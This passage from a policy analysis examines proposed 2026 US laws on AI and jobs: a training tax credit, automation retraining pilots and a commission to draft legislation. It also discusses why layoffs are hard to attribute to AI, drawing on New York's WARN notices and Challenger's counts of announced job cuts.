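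Rejected applicants are a good comparison group because they also wanted training, but officials scored the applications and may have picked companies that would have done better anyway. Martins suggests that the results may be partly due to the program's design, which required companies to justify their training in an application and pay part of the cost. H.R. 7576 would keep the cost-sharing but drop the application. That would make the credit much faster to expand, which is relevant to GovAI's question about speed, but no official would check whether the training was new before the government paid for it.

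Most of the other evidence is closer to the English result than the Portuguese one. *Evaluation of the Employer Ownership of Skills Pilot, Round 1* found no significant increase in the number of staff trained under a later British scheme that gave employers direct access to public training funds. *Inefficiencies in Subsidising Training of Employees* (Falch and Oosterbeek, 2012) reviewed the English pilots and two randomized trials, one Swiss and one Dutch, that gave the money to individuals. At least 60% of the subsidies replaced private spending, so governments paid €2.50 or more for each extra euro of training.

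Giving workers the money can still get more of them into training. Hidalgo, Oosterbeek and Webbink's *The Impact of Training Vouchers on Low-skilled Workers* (2014), a randomized Dutch trial, found that €1,000 vouchers raised participation by almost 20 percentage points over two years, from a base of 45%. But nearly 60% of the vouchers' value was deadweight, meaning it paid for training people would have taken anyway.

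More training doesn't guarantee better jobs, either. Italy offered manufacturers a tax credit for training in digital technologies such as robotics and data analysis, at 30% for large companies, 50% for medium-sized ones and 70% for small ones. In *The effects of Italy’s Industry 4.0 adoption and training program*, Caloffi, Gastaldi and colleagues (2024) compared companies that used both this credit and a tax break for new equipment with similar companies that used neither. The companies that used both took on more workers, but their productivity and average wages didn't improve. These are early results, and they don't show how much of the training would have happened without the credit.

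### Who would get the training

The credit can only help people whose employers are willing to train them. The retailer could claim the credit for the 500 staff it retrains in the same quarter that it lays off 100 support agents, who would get nothing. Freelancers and graduates looking for a first job would get nothing either. The bill doesn't require employers to keep the people they train, or to give them a credential they could show another employer.

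The sponsors argue that workers need AI skills while they are still employed. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan AI Workforce Training Act*, from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office (2026), says the credit would help people use AI tools to be more productive and "remain competitive" as jobs change. It doesn't mention people who have already lost their jobs. Maria Flynn, who runs the nonprofit Jobs for the Future, argued for early training more directly when she endorsed Warner's bill, saying that workers need new skills "before they exit the labor market". The argument for early training is reasonable, given the mixed record of public training for people who have lost work. It is weakest for jobs that an employer has decided to automate, since the employer has little reason to train someone for a job it plans to eliminate.

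A later bill might reach a few more people. In June 2026, Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposed tax credits for companies that train and hire workers through partnerships with colleges, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New bill would reward companies for training and hiring the human workforce* (2026).

### Publicity, cost and status

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Treasury, Labor and Commerce Departments would have to start a campaign to advertise the credit. They would run webinars and distribute leaflets in several languages through small business development centers, trade associations and workforce boards. This could help small firms without a tax department. But Abramovsky and colleagues thought wide marketing of the English pilots had helped attract employers who would have trained their staff anyway.

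The departments would report to Congress every year on the campaign and its "measurable outcomes". The bill doesn't require them to determine how much extra training the credit produced or whether trainees kept their jobs.

Neither the bill nor Gottheimer's press release includes an estimate of the cost, which would depend almost entirely on how many employers claimed. If they claimed for ten million workers, roughly 6% of people in work, at the retailer's $150 each, the credits would total $1.5 billion a year, more than states received for dislocated workers in fiscal year 2024. At the full $2,500 each, the total would be $25 billion. The government would recover about a fifth of either sum through smaller deductions.

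Al Green, a Texas Democrat, became the bill's second cosponsor in March 2026, according to the policy-tracking site PRIA. In June the bill was still with the House Committee on Ways and Means, which handles taxes, according to Modern Action's *Contact Congress about H.R. 7576* (2026). As of July, IFEBP's *U.S. Legislative Tracker*, a list from an association for employee benefit plans, showed no action on Warner's bill since the day he introduced it. Both bills would create a section 45BB of the tax code, so Congress would have to renumber one of the sections to pass both.

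## The Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act: retraining pilots

The Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act (S. 3877), from Dick Durbin and Raphael Warnock, would pay local partnerships to retrain people who have lost their jobs to automation or are likely to. Unlike the tax credit in the AI Workforce Training Act, it could help people whose employers have already let them go. It would also authorize an extra $40 million a year for National Dislocated Worker Grants, which the Labor Department already awards after big layoffs and disasters. Brad Schneider's House version (H.R. 7585) is nearly identical, but its funding would start and end a year later.

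### Who could run a pilot

The Labor Department would choose among competing applications and could fund each pilot for up to four years. Under the Senate text in the Congressional Record (2026), only partnerships built around an industry could apply. A partnership would normally include several employers, a union or other labor representative, and a college or other training provider. It would also need a state or local workforce board and an economic development organization.

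The retailer from the earlier examples couldn't apply alone, but it could join with other local retailers. Local workforce boards, which the Workforce of the Future Act leaves out of its $90 million in training grants, could take part too. WIOA already requires these boards to develop industry partnerships, so many places would only need to add a member or two to an existing partnership.

A partnership could spend its grant on:

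- training, including basic education alongside job skills
- equipment and technology for the training
- a stipend for trainees
- help for employers in creating a staff position to support the training
- job search and "other transitional assistance" for workers in industries with high job losses.

Modern Action adds child care and transportation to this list. The bill gives priority to partnerships that will provide them but doesn't name either as a permitted use, so a partnership would have to argue that they count as transitional assistance or find the money elsewhere.

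Every application would need a plan to teach technology skills. The bill suggests coding, systems engineering and information security. Partnerships could choose other skills, and probably should, given how exposed programming jobs are to language models.

The bill authorizes "such sums as may be necessary" for the pilots. Congress could therefore provide $5 million, $500 million or nothing.

### Which places come first

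The Labor Department would first have to favor areas with a high percentage of people who face barriers to employment, regardless of the areas' exposure to automation. WIOA's long list of these groups includes people with low incomes, people with disabilities, people aged 55 and over, single parents, former prisoners and the long-term unemployed.

If money remained, the department would favor partnerships that meet any one of four conditions:

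- They are in an area with many industries that automation is likely to affect, or many that are in demand.
- They would train people who already have jobs, and their employers intend to hire new workers into the trainees' old posts.
- They would provide benefits such as paid leave, child care or a transportation stipend.
- They would develop a curriculum for employers and training providers across the region to share.

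A town with growing hospitals and little automation could rank as high as a town full of call centers because of the "or" in the first condition. The second condition is an odd fit for a bill about automation. The retailer wouldn't meet it by retraining support agents whose jobs it plans to cut, because it wouldn't hire anyone to replace them. A hospital that trained orderlies as technicians and then hired more orderlies would meet it, even though automation may not threaten those orderlies.

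One of the bill's findings is that job losses from automation are more likely to affect women, people of color and workers who earn less than $40,000 a year. The same sentence appears in the 2021 version, which predates ChatGPT. "GPTs are GPTs" later found that higher-paid jobs tend to be more exposed to language models. Low-paid workers usually have smaller savings to fall back on, so there is still a case for putting poorer areas first. But the pilots might reach few of the office workers whose jobs language models could change most.

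### What the pilots would report

Within a year of finishing, each partnership would have to tell the Labor Department how many people it trained, how many moved into new positions, how many of them entered in-demand fields, and what trainees earned. It would break down the results by type of training and by age, gender and race.

It would also report the percentage of trainees "in education or training activities, or in employment" in the second and fourth quarters after they left. A former support agent who started another course because she couldn't find a job would count as a success. WIOA's equivalent measure for adults counts only people in work. The pilots could therefore look better than ordinary WIOA courses without getting more people into jobs.

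The bill doesn't require an outside evaluation or a comparison with similar people who had no training. Its timetable would also make it hard to expand what works. If the Labor Department awarded the first four-year grants in July 2027, the projects would end in June 2031 and their reports would be due by June 2032. The authorization would run out in September 2030 under the Senate bill, or September 2031 under the House bill, so Congress would have to decide whether to renew the pilots before it had the final results. Those results would also be incomplete, because the fourth quarter after leaving would be April to June 2032 for someone who finished training in June 2031, and the partnership would be unlikely to have that quarter's data by the deadline.

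### Optional training through local boards

Section 5 of the bill would amend WIOA's list of activities that local boards may fund, adding training for people who are, or are likely to become, dislocated workers because of automation. Every activity on that list, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 29—Labor*, is optional, and the bill provides no extra money for the new one.

A press release from Sen. Raphael Warnock's office, *Warnock, Durbin Introduce Bill Supporting American Workforce in Automation Era*, claims the bill would ensure that WIOA programs include workers dislocated by automation, but WIOA already covers those workers. The release is undated and may be for an earlier version of the bill, but the WIOA amendment is the same in the 2021 and 2026 texts.

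The amendment could matter more to people who still have their jobs. Boards can already train them to avert layoffs, but can spend no more than 20% of their local funds on it, and an employer with more than 100 workers must pay at least half the cost. The new item has neither restriction, so read literally, it would let a board pay the full cost of retraining the retailer's agents before any layoffs. That might save some jobs, but it might also pay for courses that a large company would have bought anyway.

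### National Dislocated Worker Grants

Most WIOA money goes to states by formula, so a state doesn't automatically get more when a big employer closes. National Dislocated Worker Grants are meant to provide extra money in such cases. Under the U.S. Code, the Labor Secretary can award them for "major economic dislocations", such as plant closures, mass layoffs and military base closures. Governors can also get grants after disasters to employ people in cleanup and rebuilding for up to a year, with a possible one-year extension.

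A state, a local board or another capable organization has to apply for a grant, and the Secretary must approve or reject the application within 45 days. That decision takes much less time than setting up a pilot.

The bill would add "advances in automation technology" to the examples of major economic dislocations. These are only examples, so a state can already apply after a mass layoff that AI caused. The new wording would help most when many employers in a region each cut a few jobs, leaving the state no single closure or mass layoff to cite. The state would still have to show that the cuts added up to a *major* dislocation.

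The bill doesn't change which people the grants can help. They must generally already be dislocated workers, a category that can include people who have received a layoff notice. Current law makes an exception for some defense contractors' staff, who can retrain while still employed if cuts in defense spending put their jobs at risk. The bill doesn't add a similar exception for workers whose jobs are at risk from automation.

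| Person | Pilots | Local WIOA funds | National Dislocated Worker Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent who lost her job to an AI system | Yes | Already eligible | Already eligible if the layoff is part of a major dislocation |
| Agent who lost his job because sales fell | No | Already eligible | Already eligible on the same condition |
| Agent still at work whose job AI may replace | Yes | Eligible now within limits, which the bill might remove | Generally only after a layoff notice or closure announcement |
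| Graduate who can't find a first job | No | Already eligible as an adult | No |

The $40 million a year would cover fiscal years 2026 to 2030 in the Senate bill and 2027 to 2031 in the House bill. Both total $200 million, but the first fiscal year in the Senate bill has already ended. The money would add to the existing reserve, which totaled $301 million in 2024, according to Manufacturing Dive. In March 2025 the Labor Department took back $75 million of a $200 million advance to the reserve, under a law that extended government funding. One year of the new money would replace just over half of that cut.

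The bill authorizes the $40 million for the whole grant program, not only for automation, so the Labor Department could spend all of it after a hurricane. If all of it went to retraining, it would pay for 8,000 people a year at $5,000 each. According to the bill's findings, the United States would have to spend nearly $8.5 billion more on training to match the average for rich countries, and $40 million is less than half of one percent of that.

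### Automation instead of AI

The bill defines automation as a device, process or system that works "without continuous input from an operator". Its examples include data analytics, robots, 3-D printing and self-driving vehicles, but it never mentions AI. A warehouse worker who loses her job to a robot could join a pilot on the same terms as a claims processor who loses his to software, and nobody would have to decide whether the software counts as AI.

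The retailer's system fits this definition easily, because it answers customers by itself. A chatbot that helps three paralegals do the work of five is a harder case, because a person types in every request. The examples include "worker augmentation technology", but list it as a type of robotics.

The definition of automation is so broad that it would also cover a dishwasher, so it would usually be harder to decide whether automation caused a job loss than whether a technology counts as automation. The bill doesn't set a standard of proof or specify who decides. One part of it refers to dislocated workers "from industries likely to be impacted by automation", which suggests a simpler approach in which a partnership could accept anyone laid off from such an industry, if the Labor Department allowed it. The definition applies only to the bill itself, so the bill would add the word "automation"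 to WIOA without defining it there.

The bill doesn't mention AI, which makes it a slightly surprising choice for GovAI's list. Other people describe it as a bill about AI. Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026) describes its goal as limiting large-scale displacement due to AI, and Warnock's press release refers to "AI and automation". But the same is true of Mark Warner's Investing in American Workers Act, which isn't on the list. Perhaps GovAI included Durbin's bill because it is at least about jobs lost to technology.

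The bill cites a World Economic Forum forecast that robots and automation will displace nearly five million more jobs than they create between 2025 and 2030. The forecast's separate estimate for AI is a net gain of about two million jobs.

### Five versions since 2018

Durbin introduced the first version on 19 December 2018, two weeks before that Congress ended. He has reintroduced it in every Congress since, and ProPublica's *Bills Similar to S.2659 in Other Congresses* lists the versions up to 2023. None has become law. The 2019 version had three cosponsors, all Democrats, and died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act of 2019* (2019).

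Early versions of the bill gave research a larger role. The *Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act of 2018* would have required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, to study the barriers to training workers in industries with high job losses from automation. Congress later requested a GAO study of automation alongside its 2021 spending law. Under the *Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act of 2021*, the pilots would have started when that study was ready or in October 2022, whichever came first, and the Labor Department would have had to use the study's findings. The 2026 bill drops the study without replacing it, so the department wouldn't have to consult any evidence on which jobs automation threatens. The PREPARE Act's forecasts would be an obvious substitute.

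Durbin and Warnock have also added the top priority for areas where many people face barriers to employment and a mention of digital literacy. The definition of automation hasn't changed since 2021, and neither has the $40 million a year, although prices have risen by more than a fifth since then.

The Senate committee has taken no recorded action on the 2026 bill. With Durbin leaving, Warnock is the natural person to reintroduce it.

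### The House rewrite of WIOA

Part of the bill's aim could become law through a different bill. Tim Walberg's bill to renew WIOA, the U.S. Congress' *A Stronger Workforce for America Act of 2026* (2026) (H.R. 8210), would add automation to the definition of a dislocated worker. It would insert "including such a closure or layoff due to advances in automation technology" after the part on permanent closures and substantial layoffs.

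"Including such" means that the closure or layoff must already qualify, so the change wouldn't make anyone newly eligible. It might reassure a caseworker who wasn't sure whether someone who lost a job to software was eligible. Walberg's bill, as introduced, doesn't define automation either.

Another part of H.R. 8210 might do more for people who still have jobs. It would expand the role of the state rapid response teams that help after large layoffs, so that they could also arrange training for current staff or steer employers toward programs that cut everyone's hours instead of laying some people off.

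The House committee approved H.R. 8210 by a party-line vote of 19 to 14 on 21 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *GOP Workforce Training Bill Advances Through House Committee* (2026). Democrats objected that the bill would help dismantle the Education Department by moving adult education programs to the Labor Department. Local workforce boards have other complaints, and the head of their national association says in NAWB's *A Stronger Workforce for America Act of 2026 Approved by House Committee* (2026) that any renewal must strengthen the boards' resources and flexibility, "not weaken" them.

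An earlier, bipartisan renewal bill passed the House in April 2024 but never became law. CC Daily's *Washington Watch* (2026), a community college news report, says that Walberg's bill, H.R. 8210, includes many of the earlier bill's elements, along with new and more partisan ones. In May it was waiting for a vote by the full House, according to NYEC's *House Education and Workforce Committee Passes WIOA Reauthorization Bill Along Party Lines* (2026). House Republicans could pass it alone, but it would normally need Democratic votes in the Senate, and no Democrat on the House committee voted for it.

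## The Economy of the Future Commission Act: a panel to draft legislation

The Economy of the Future Commission Act (S. 4046), from Mark Warner and Mike Rounds, would create a temporary panel of legislators and outside experts to recommend new laws on retraining, unemployment insurance, taxes and other subjects. The other five bills each choose something to measure or pay for, while this one would leave most of those choices to the panel. Jay Obernolte and Sara Jacobs lead the House companion (H.R. 8345).

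The bill itself appropriates $5.25 million, so the commission wouldn't need a separate spending law, unlike the grant programs in the other bills.

### Who would sit on the commission

The *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* would have the party leaders in Congress appoint the commission's ten voting members. The Speaker of the House and the Senate majority leader would choose three each, and the two minority leaders would choose two each. Each leader must pick exactly one legislator, from the leader's own chamber, so the voting members would be four legislators and six outsiders. FedScoop incorrectly describes all ten as members of Congress. The deputy secretaries of Education, Labor, Commerce and the Treasury would be nonvoting members.

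The outsiders must be nationally recognized for their knowledge of AI technology, education, workforce retraining or taxation. Unemployment insurance isn't on that list, although the commission must make recommendations about it. The bill reserves no seat for a union or an employer, and it bars anyone with "any personal or financial interest" in the commission's duties. Those duties range from school policy to power for data centers, so a strict reading would exclude a community college president as well as an AI executive.

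The bill calls for "consensus" recommendations but doesn't define the term, and the commission would decide by a simple majority of those present and voting. When one party controls both chambers, as Republicans do in this Congress, its leaders appoint six of the ten voting members. Those six could approve a report over the objections of the other four.

The minority's protection comes from the co-chairs, one Democrat and one Republican, who call the meetings and sign the subpoenas. A Democratic co-chair could probably stop a partisan report by refusing to schedule a vote on it, though the commission might then issue no report at all.

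### What it would study

The commission would have to evaluate how AI is affecting government data, job-training programs, education and the social safety net. The bill adds ten more subjects, many only loosely connected to jobs. They include safety rules for self-driving vehicles, supply chains for robotics, electricity for data centers and whether small businesses should use AI models that anyone can download. A staff of about 20 would struggle to cover all this well, and $5.25 million wouldn't pay for many more, since 20 people at $200,000 a year each would cost $5 million over 15 months. However, federal agencies could lend employees for free.

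The commission's most demanding task is the interim report, which must estimate how much AI will change employment in every six-digit NAICS industry 5 and 10 years after the bill becomes law. There are about 1,000 such industries, so the commission would need about 2,000 estimates. The PREPARE Act would give the Labor Department twice as long as the commission has to forecast employment in as few as 15 occupations.

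Industry estimates would also make it hard to see some of the workers the commission is supposed to help. Contact centers have their own six-digit code, so the retailer's outside call center would have a separate estimate, but the retailer's own support agents would be counted with cashiers and store managers in the total for its branch of retail.

The commission must say how confident it is in the estimates, but nobody has to check their accuracy later, and the commission would close years before the first ones could be checked. The interim report must also estimate federal revenue 5 and 10 years ahead, comment on whether AI will raise or lower it, and direct the public to free resources about AI, but it doesn't have to make any recommendations.

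### Thirteen months from the President's signature

Both report deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law, not from the commission's first meeting. If the President signed it on 3 January 2027, the last day of this Congress, the timetable would be:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders appoint the members | 45 days after enactment | 17 February 2027 |
| First meeting | 60 days after enactment | 4 March 2027 |
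| Interim report | 7 months after enactment | 3 August 2027 |
| Final report | 13 months after enactment | 3 February 2028 |
| Four cabinet secretaries assess the report | 60 days after the final report | 3 April 2028 |
| Commission closes | 120 days, counted from the final report | 1 June 2028 |

The commission would therefore have five months between its first meeting and the interim report, or less if the leaders were slow to appoint members.

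### Subpoenas and private meetings

The commission could hold hearings, get data from federal agencies and subpoena witnesses and documents. For example, it could demand the retailer's internal estimate of how many support agents its AI system would replace. Refusing to comply could be a crime. This power is stronger than anything in the Clarity Act, which has no penalty for a company that doesn't report.

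The bill exempts the commission from the Freedom of Information Act and from the law that makes most federal advisory committees meet in public. Companies might speak more frankly in private, and legislators might find it easier to compromise. But outsiders would have little way to check how the commission reached its estimates, or which companies influenced its recommendations. The commission could also accept donated services and property, though not money, and the bill doesn't require it to disclose the donors.

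### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

Mittal and Manning say the commission is modeled on the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up in August 2018 to devise a strategy against major cyberattacks. The *Economy of the Future Commission Act Section-by-Section*, from Senator Mark Warner's office, lists the clauses Warner copied from the law that created that commission, including those on meetings, voting, powers and staff.

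The name comes from a 1953 exercise in which President Eisenhower had three teams argue for rival strategies toward the Soviet Union. The cyber commission likewise had separate groups develop competing approaches before it combined them. It had four legislators, six outside experts and four senior officials. Its co-chairs were Angus King, an independent senator from Maine, and Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin. (King couldn't co-chair Warner's commission, because he doesn't belong to either party.)

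The Solarium Commission made more than 80 recommendations in its March 2020 report. Its staff also wrote more than 50 legislative proposals as bill text, which congressional committees could copy into their own bills. Warner's bill calls for "legislative recommendations" but doesn't require its commission to write them as bill text.

King and Gallagher also sat on the armed services committees, which write the annual defense authorization bill. So did another commissioner, Jim Langevin, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for military cyber policy. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than six decades, so the commissioners were helping to write a bill they could expect to pass. The commission counted about 25 of its recommendations in the bill that became law in January 2021, including one that created the post of National Cyber Director in the White House.

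Congress also extended the commission's life to the end of 2021, and a nonprofit successor has kept pressing for the remaining proposals. In 2024 the successor counted about 80% of the original 82 recommendations as implemented or close to it. That figure includes steps agencies took without a new law, so it doesn't measure the share that Congress enacted. In 2025 the successor reported that nearly a quarter of the fully implemented recommendations had lost that status, partly because of cuts to cybersecurity staff and budgets.

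Warner can copy the Solarium Commission's structure, but he can't rely on the annual defense bill to pass his commission's proposals. Cybersecurity fits naturally into defense legislation, and many of the Solarium Commission's proposals reorganized agencies at fairly low cost. Changes to unemployment insurance and taxes are much more expensive and partisan. Labor law also has no bill that Congress reliably passes each year, as WIOA's lapsed authorization shows.

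The bill also doesn't guarantee a seat to the Senate Finance Committee or the House Ways and Means Committee, which write most laws on taxes and unemployment insurance. The leaders must "endeavor" to represent 12 committees with only four legislators. That is close to impossible in the House, where members of Ways and Means, Energy and Commerce, and Appropriations normally serve on no other committee.

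The bill also doesn't require Congress to vote on the recommendations. Congress has sometimes set stricter rules for itself. When commissions recommended closing military bases, the closures went ahead if the President approved the list and Congress didn't pass a resolution to block it. The Solarium Commission got recommendations enacted without a procedure like that, but they could be added to the defense bill.

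### The National Security Commission on AI

The same 2018 defense law created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had 15 members and no sitting legislators. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Other members included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The ethics clause in Warner's bill would very likely have barred them from serving.

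| | Economy of the Future Commission | Cyberspace Solarium Commission | National Security Commission on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting legislators | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Other members | 6 experts, 4 nonvoting officials | 6 experts, 4 officials | 15 |
| Time from law to final report | 13 months (deadline) | 19 months | About 31 months |
| Time open after the final report | About 4 months | About 21 months | About 7 months |

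The AI commission took much longer to finish, but it sent Congress batches of recommendations during 2020, before its final report. These came in time for that year's defense bill, which set up a Defense Department steering committee on emerging technology along the lines the commission had suggested. Congress did less with the commission's more expensive ideas. The final report called for non-defense spending on AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026, and Congress has provided far less.

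The AI commission also tried to keep its records and meetings private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, sued, and a federal judge ruled that the open-records and open-meetings laws applied to the commission. Warner's bill would prevent a similar ruling by exempting its commission from those laws.

The Solarium Commission's record suggests that Warner's panel should stay open longer. The commission's biggest success came almost ten months after its report, while Warner's panel would close about four months after its own report.

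### A way to reach agreement, or a way to put it off

Warner and Rounds want the commission for somewhat different reasons. In *Warner, Rounds Unveil Bipartisan Plan to Prepare American Workers* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), Warner talks mostly about helping people whose jobs AI disrupts, and Rounds about "American dominance in AI". A commission lets them work together without first agreeing on a tax or a benefit. The legislators on it would also have time to trade concessions and could defend the result to their own parties.

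Google, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the bill, along with several universities and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, whose president had criticized the Clarity Act. The list of endorsers includes no union. Such broad business support is useful, but it is weak evidence of agreement about policy because the bill wouldn't cost these companies anything. A commission proposal for higher unemployment benefits and a tax to pay for them would be a harder test.

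Josh New of SeedAI, a nonprofit, defends the commission because there are still "far more questions than answers" about AI's effect on the economy. That is a good reason to study the subject, but 13 months may not be enough to answer many of them. AI can change a great deal in that time, and some of the evidence would be out of date before the commission reported. Congress would then need months or years to pass anything.

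The problem a commission was created to address can also ease before it reports. Congress created a commission on automation in 1964, when unemployment was about 5%. By the time the commission reported in early 1966, the rate had fallen below 4%, and the commission's proposal for a guaranteed minimum income never became law.

Others want Congress to act sooner. Human Resources Director's *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies* (2026) quotes a warning that "we cannot improvise our strategy and institutions" once the transformation is under way. That warning supports planning ahead, which a commission could do, but it doesn't support waiting for the commission's report before starting anything else. In September 2026 Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a bill that would move directly to job training and a stronger safety net, paid for by AI companies.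 Jason Goldman, a former White House official, supports the bill in Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), saying that when he was building internet platforms, he saw policy arrive "years after the consequences did".

Private groups are already doing some of the commission's work. Gina Raimondo, a Democratic former commerce secretary, and Paul Ryan, a Republican former Speaker, lead the Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce, which plans to produce "policy playbooks" within a year. The Special Competitive Studies Project, Schmidt's successor to the AI commission, ran a task force with the chip company Nvidia that has already finished. The task force's final report of December 2026 makes 19 recommendations, ideally for action within 12 to 24 months, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges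 Action*. If Warner's bill became law in January, its commission would report 14 months into that period. But these private groups can't subpoena a company's records and don't give serving legislators a reason to negotiate with each other.

Warner answers the charge of delay partly with the interim report, which would give Congress some numbers after seven months. He has also kept pushing other measures instead of waiting for a commission. The bill's press release promotes the Clarity Act, his training tax credit and his letter asking federal agencies for better data.

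The commission could reduce the delay itself by publishing each recommendation when it was ready, as the AI commission did. The bill doesn't prevent this, but the sponsors could require it by adding recommendations to the interim report. The obvious ones to publish early are those that don't depend on a forecast, such as adding occupations to the wage records that employers already send to states.

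### Where the bill stands

The Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and was still at the "Introduced" stage in August 2026. The House version went to five committees, led by the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. LegiScan's *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026) shows no action on the House version since its introduction on 16 April. Neither chamber sent the bill to its tax committee.

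Small bills can pass the Senate quickly if nobody objects, but one senator can stop them. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that two other Warner bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate around the start of October. A Republican objection blocked his separate bill on AI safety.

Obernolte left the commission out of his larger AI bill, an obvious place for it. His office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* includes a whole title on the workforce but no commission. The draft relies instead on the research hub's report on policy options. That would avoid having to appoint a new body, but the hub's staff would have no subpoena power and no legislators to turn their proposals into a bill. They would also have five months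 longer to report than the commission.

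## Whether a lost job can be traced to AI

The commission's estimates, the Clarity Act's employer reports and the PREPARE Act's layoff notices all depend on identifying which jobs AI has eliminated. GovAI doubts that anyone can do this reliably, and the evidence so far supports that doubt. When New York asked employers on an official form whether AI had eliminated jobs, none of the first 162 said yes. Yet employers across the country publicly blamed AI for 142,393 planned job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026.

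### Why an honest employer can't give one number

An employer can't observe how many people it would have employed without AI. Interest rates, a bad year for sales, earlier over-hiring and a reorganization may all have contributed to the same job cuts.

Suppose a retailer, larger than the one in the earlier examples, has 1,000 support agents. Its sales fall, so customers ask 20% fewer questions. In the same year it installs an AI system that answers 40% of the questions that do come in. If it keeps just enough agents to answer the rest, it needs:

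| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Sales hold steady** | 1,000 agents | 600 agents |
| **Sales fall** | 800 agents | 480 agents |

The retailer ends the year with 480 agents, having cut 520 jobs. With the same fall in sales but no AI, it would have kept 800, so AI accounts for 320 of the cuts, or 62%. But if sales had held steady, AI would have eliminated 400 jobs, which is 77% of 520. The retailer could defend either figure as the percentage "attributable" to AI that it would give in the PREPARE Act's notice. The 62% figure is better because it compares what happened with what would have happened without AI.

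A real retailer also wouldn't know that it would have employed 800 agents without AI. It might instead have moved 300 of those jobs to a call center in Manila, leaving 500 agents in the United States. AI's effect on its US employment would then be only 20 jobs.

People can also lose their jobs because of AI without being replaced by it, as when a company lays them off to pay for data centers. The Clarity Act's count of layoffs would leave such cases out. The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts* (2026) quotes a former employee of the software company Oracle, which cut 21,000 roles in 2026 because of increased investment in AI. The former employee says the company pressed staff to use AI and was training it to replace them, so spending on AI and replacement by AI could both explain the loss of the same job.

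### Reasons to blame AI and reasons to hide it

Executives often have a motive to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Fortune (2026) that companies credit AI in the headline of an announcement but often write in the text only that they expect AI to cover the work. He thinks they do this because investors want to hear it. Investors sometimes reward talk of AI. Shares in the sneaker maker Allbirds rose about 600% after it announced a pivot to AI, according to CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs*.

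Economists cited in Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts* suspect that tariffs, over-hiring during the pandemic and a push for higher profits caused many of the cuts that companies blamed on AI. In 2025 employers cited AI for more than 54,000 job cuts and tariffs for fewer than 8,000. The other explanations are less flattering than AI, because an executive who blames tariffs is criticizing the president's policy and one who blames over-hiring is admitting a mistake.

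Some companies have a motive to hide AI's role in job cuts. Andy Challenger of Challenger, Gray & Christmas told CFO Dive that companies may avoid mentioning AI because they "don't want press on it". At the time, his firm had found only 75 cuts explicitly attributed to AI, and he suspected that others were in a vaguer category called "technological update". Naming AI may also make a company's remaining staff less willing to help train the system.

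These motives don't cancel out, because they depend on the audience. The same company might emphasize AI to its shareholders and leave it off a form for the state labor department.

### What New York employers answered

In January 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, told the state labor department to gather more information from employers planning mass layoffs. Until then, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY*, the evidence on how many workers AI was replacing was largely anecdotal. Since March 2025 the state's online form for WARN notices has included a checkbox for employers to report that "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that checks it must name the technology.

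In almost a year, 162 employers in New York filed more than 750 WARN notices covering nearly 28,300 workers, and none listed AI as a reason, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI*. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026), a review of the first year, reported that there were still none in mid-May 2026. Employers gave reasons such as economic conditions, lost contracts, bankruptcy, a sale of the business or relocation.

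In the first eleven months of 2025, employers nationwide cited AI for about 4.7% of the job cuts they announced. If New York's employers had cited it at the same rate in their layoff notices, they would have linked roughly 1,300 layoffs to AI.

Some employers probably left the box blank when they should have checked it. The question covers every kind of automation that "contributed" to a layoff, so a true zero would mean that no software, robot or self-checkout machine played even a small part in any of 750 layoffs. It's possible that AI itself had caused no layoffs large enough to require a notice in New York.

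New York added the question to the form without changing the law behind it, so employers may not know whether they have to answer, according to National Law Review. The state also hasn't explained what counts as automation, or whether it must be the main cause of a layoff or only a contributing one. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, expects the checkbox to achieve little without clear guidance.

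The PREPARE Act would fix part of this by putting its question in the statute and requiring guidance from the Labor Department. Other states may show whether that is enough. Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to say in layoff notices whether the cuts relate to AI or other technological change. California will require notice of AI's role from July 2027, and its employment department will have to publish a quarterly statewide summary.

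The broader New York bill awaiting Hochul's signature in late August would require annual reports from listed companies and from businesses with more than 50 employees. According to the New York State Senate, the reports would cover hours cut because of AI as well as jobs lost and posts left empty. The Clarity Act's four counts leave out hours, but the New York bill would still leave employers to decide for themselves what AI had caused.

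### What the Challenger count measures

Companies hire Challenger, Gray & Christmas to help the workers they lay off find new jobs. The firm's researchers add up planned job cuts from companies' public statements and government filings, and sort them by the reason the employer gave. They began tracking AI as a reason in 2023. The firm's *2025 Year-End Challenger Report* lists 54,836 planned cuts in 2025 for which employers cited AI.

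By the end of November, the total for 2026 was 160% higher than at the same point a year earlier, according to Thomas (2026), in *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026*. It didn't rise steadily:

| Period in 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to July | 112,713 | 16,100 |
| August to October | 8,688 | 2,900 |
| November | 20,992 | 20,992 |

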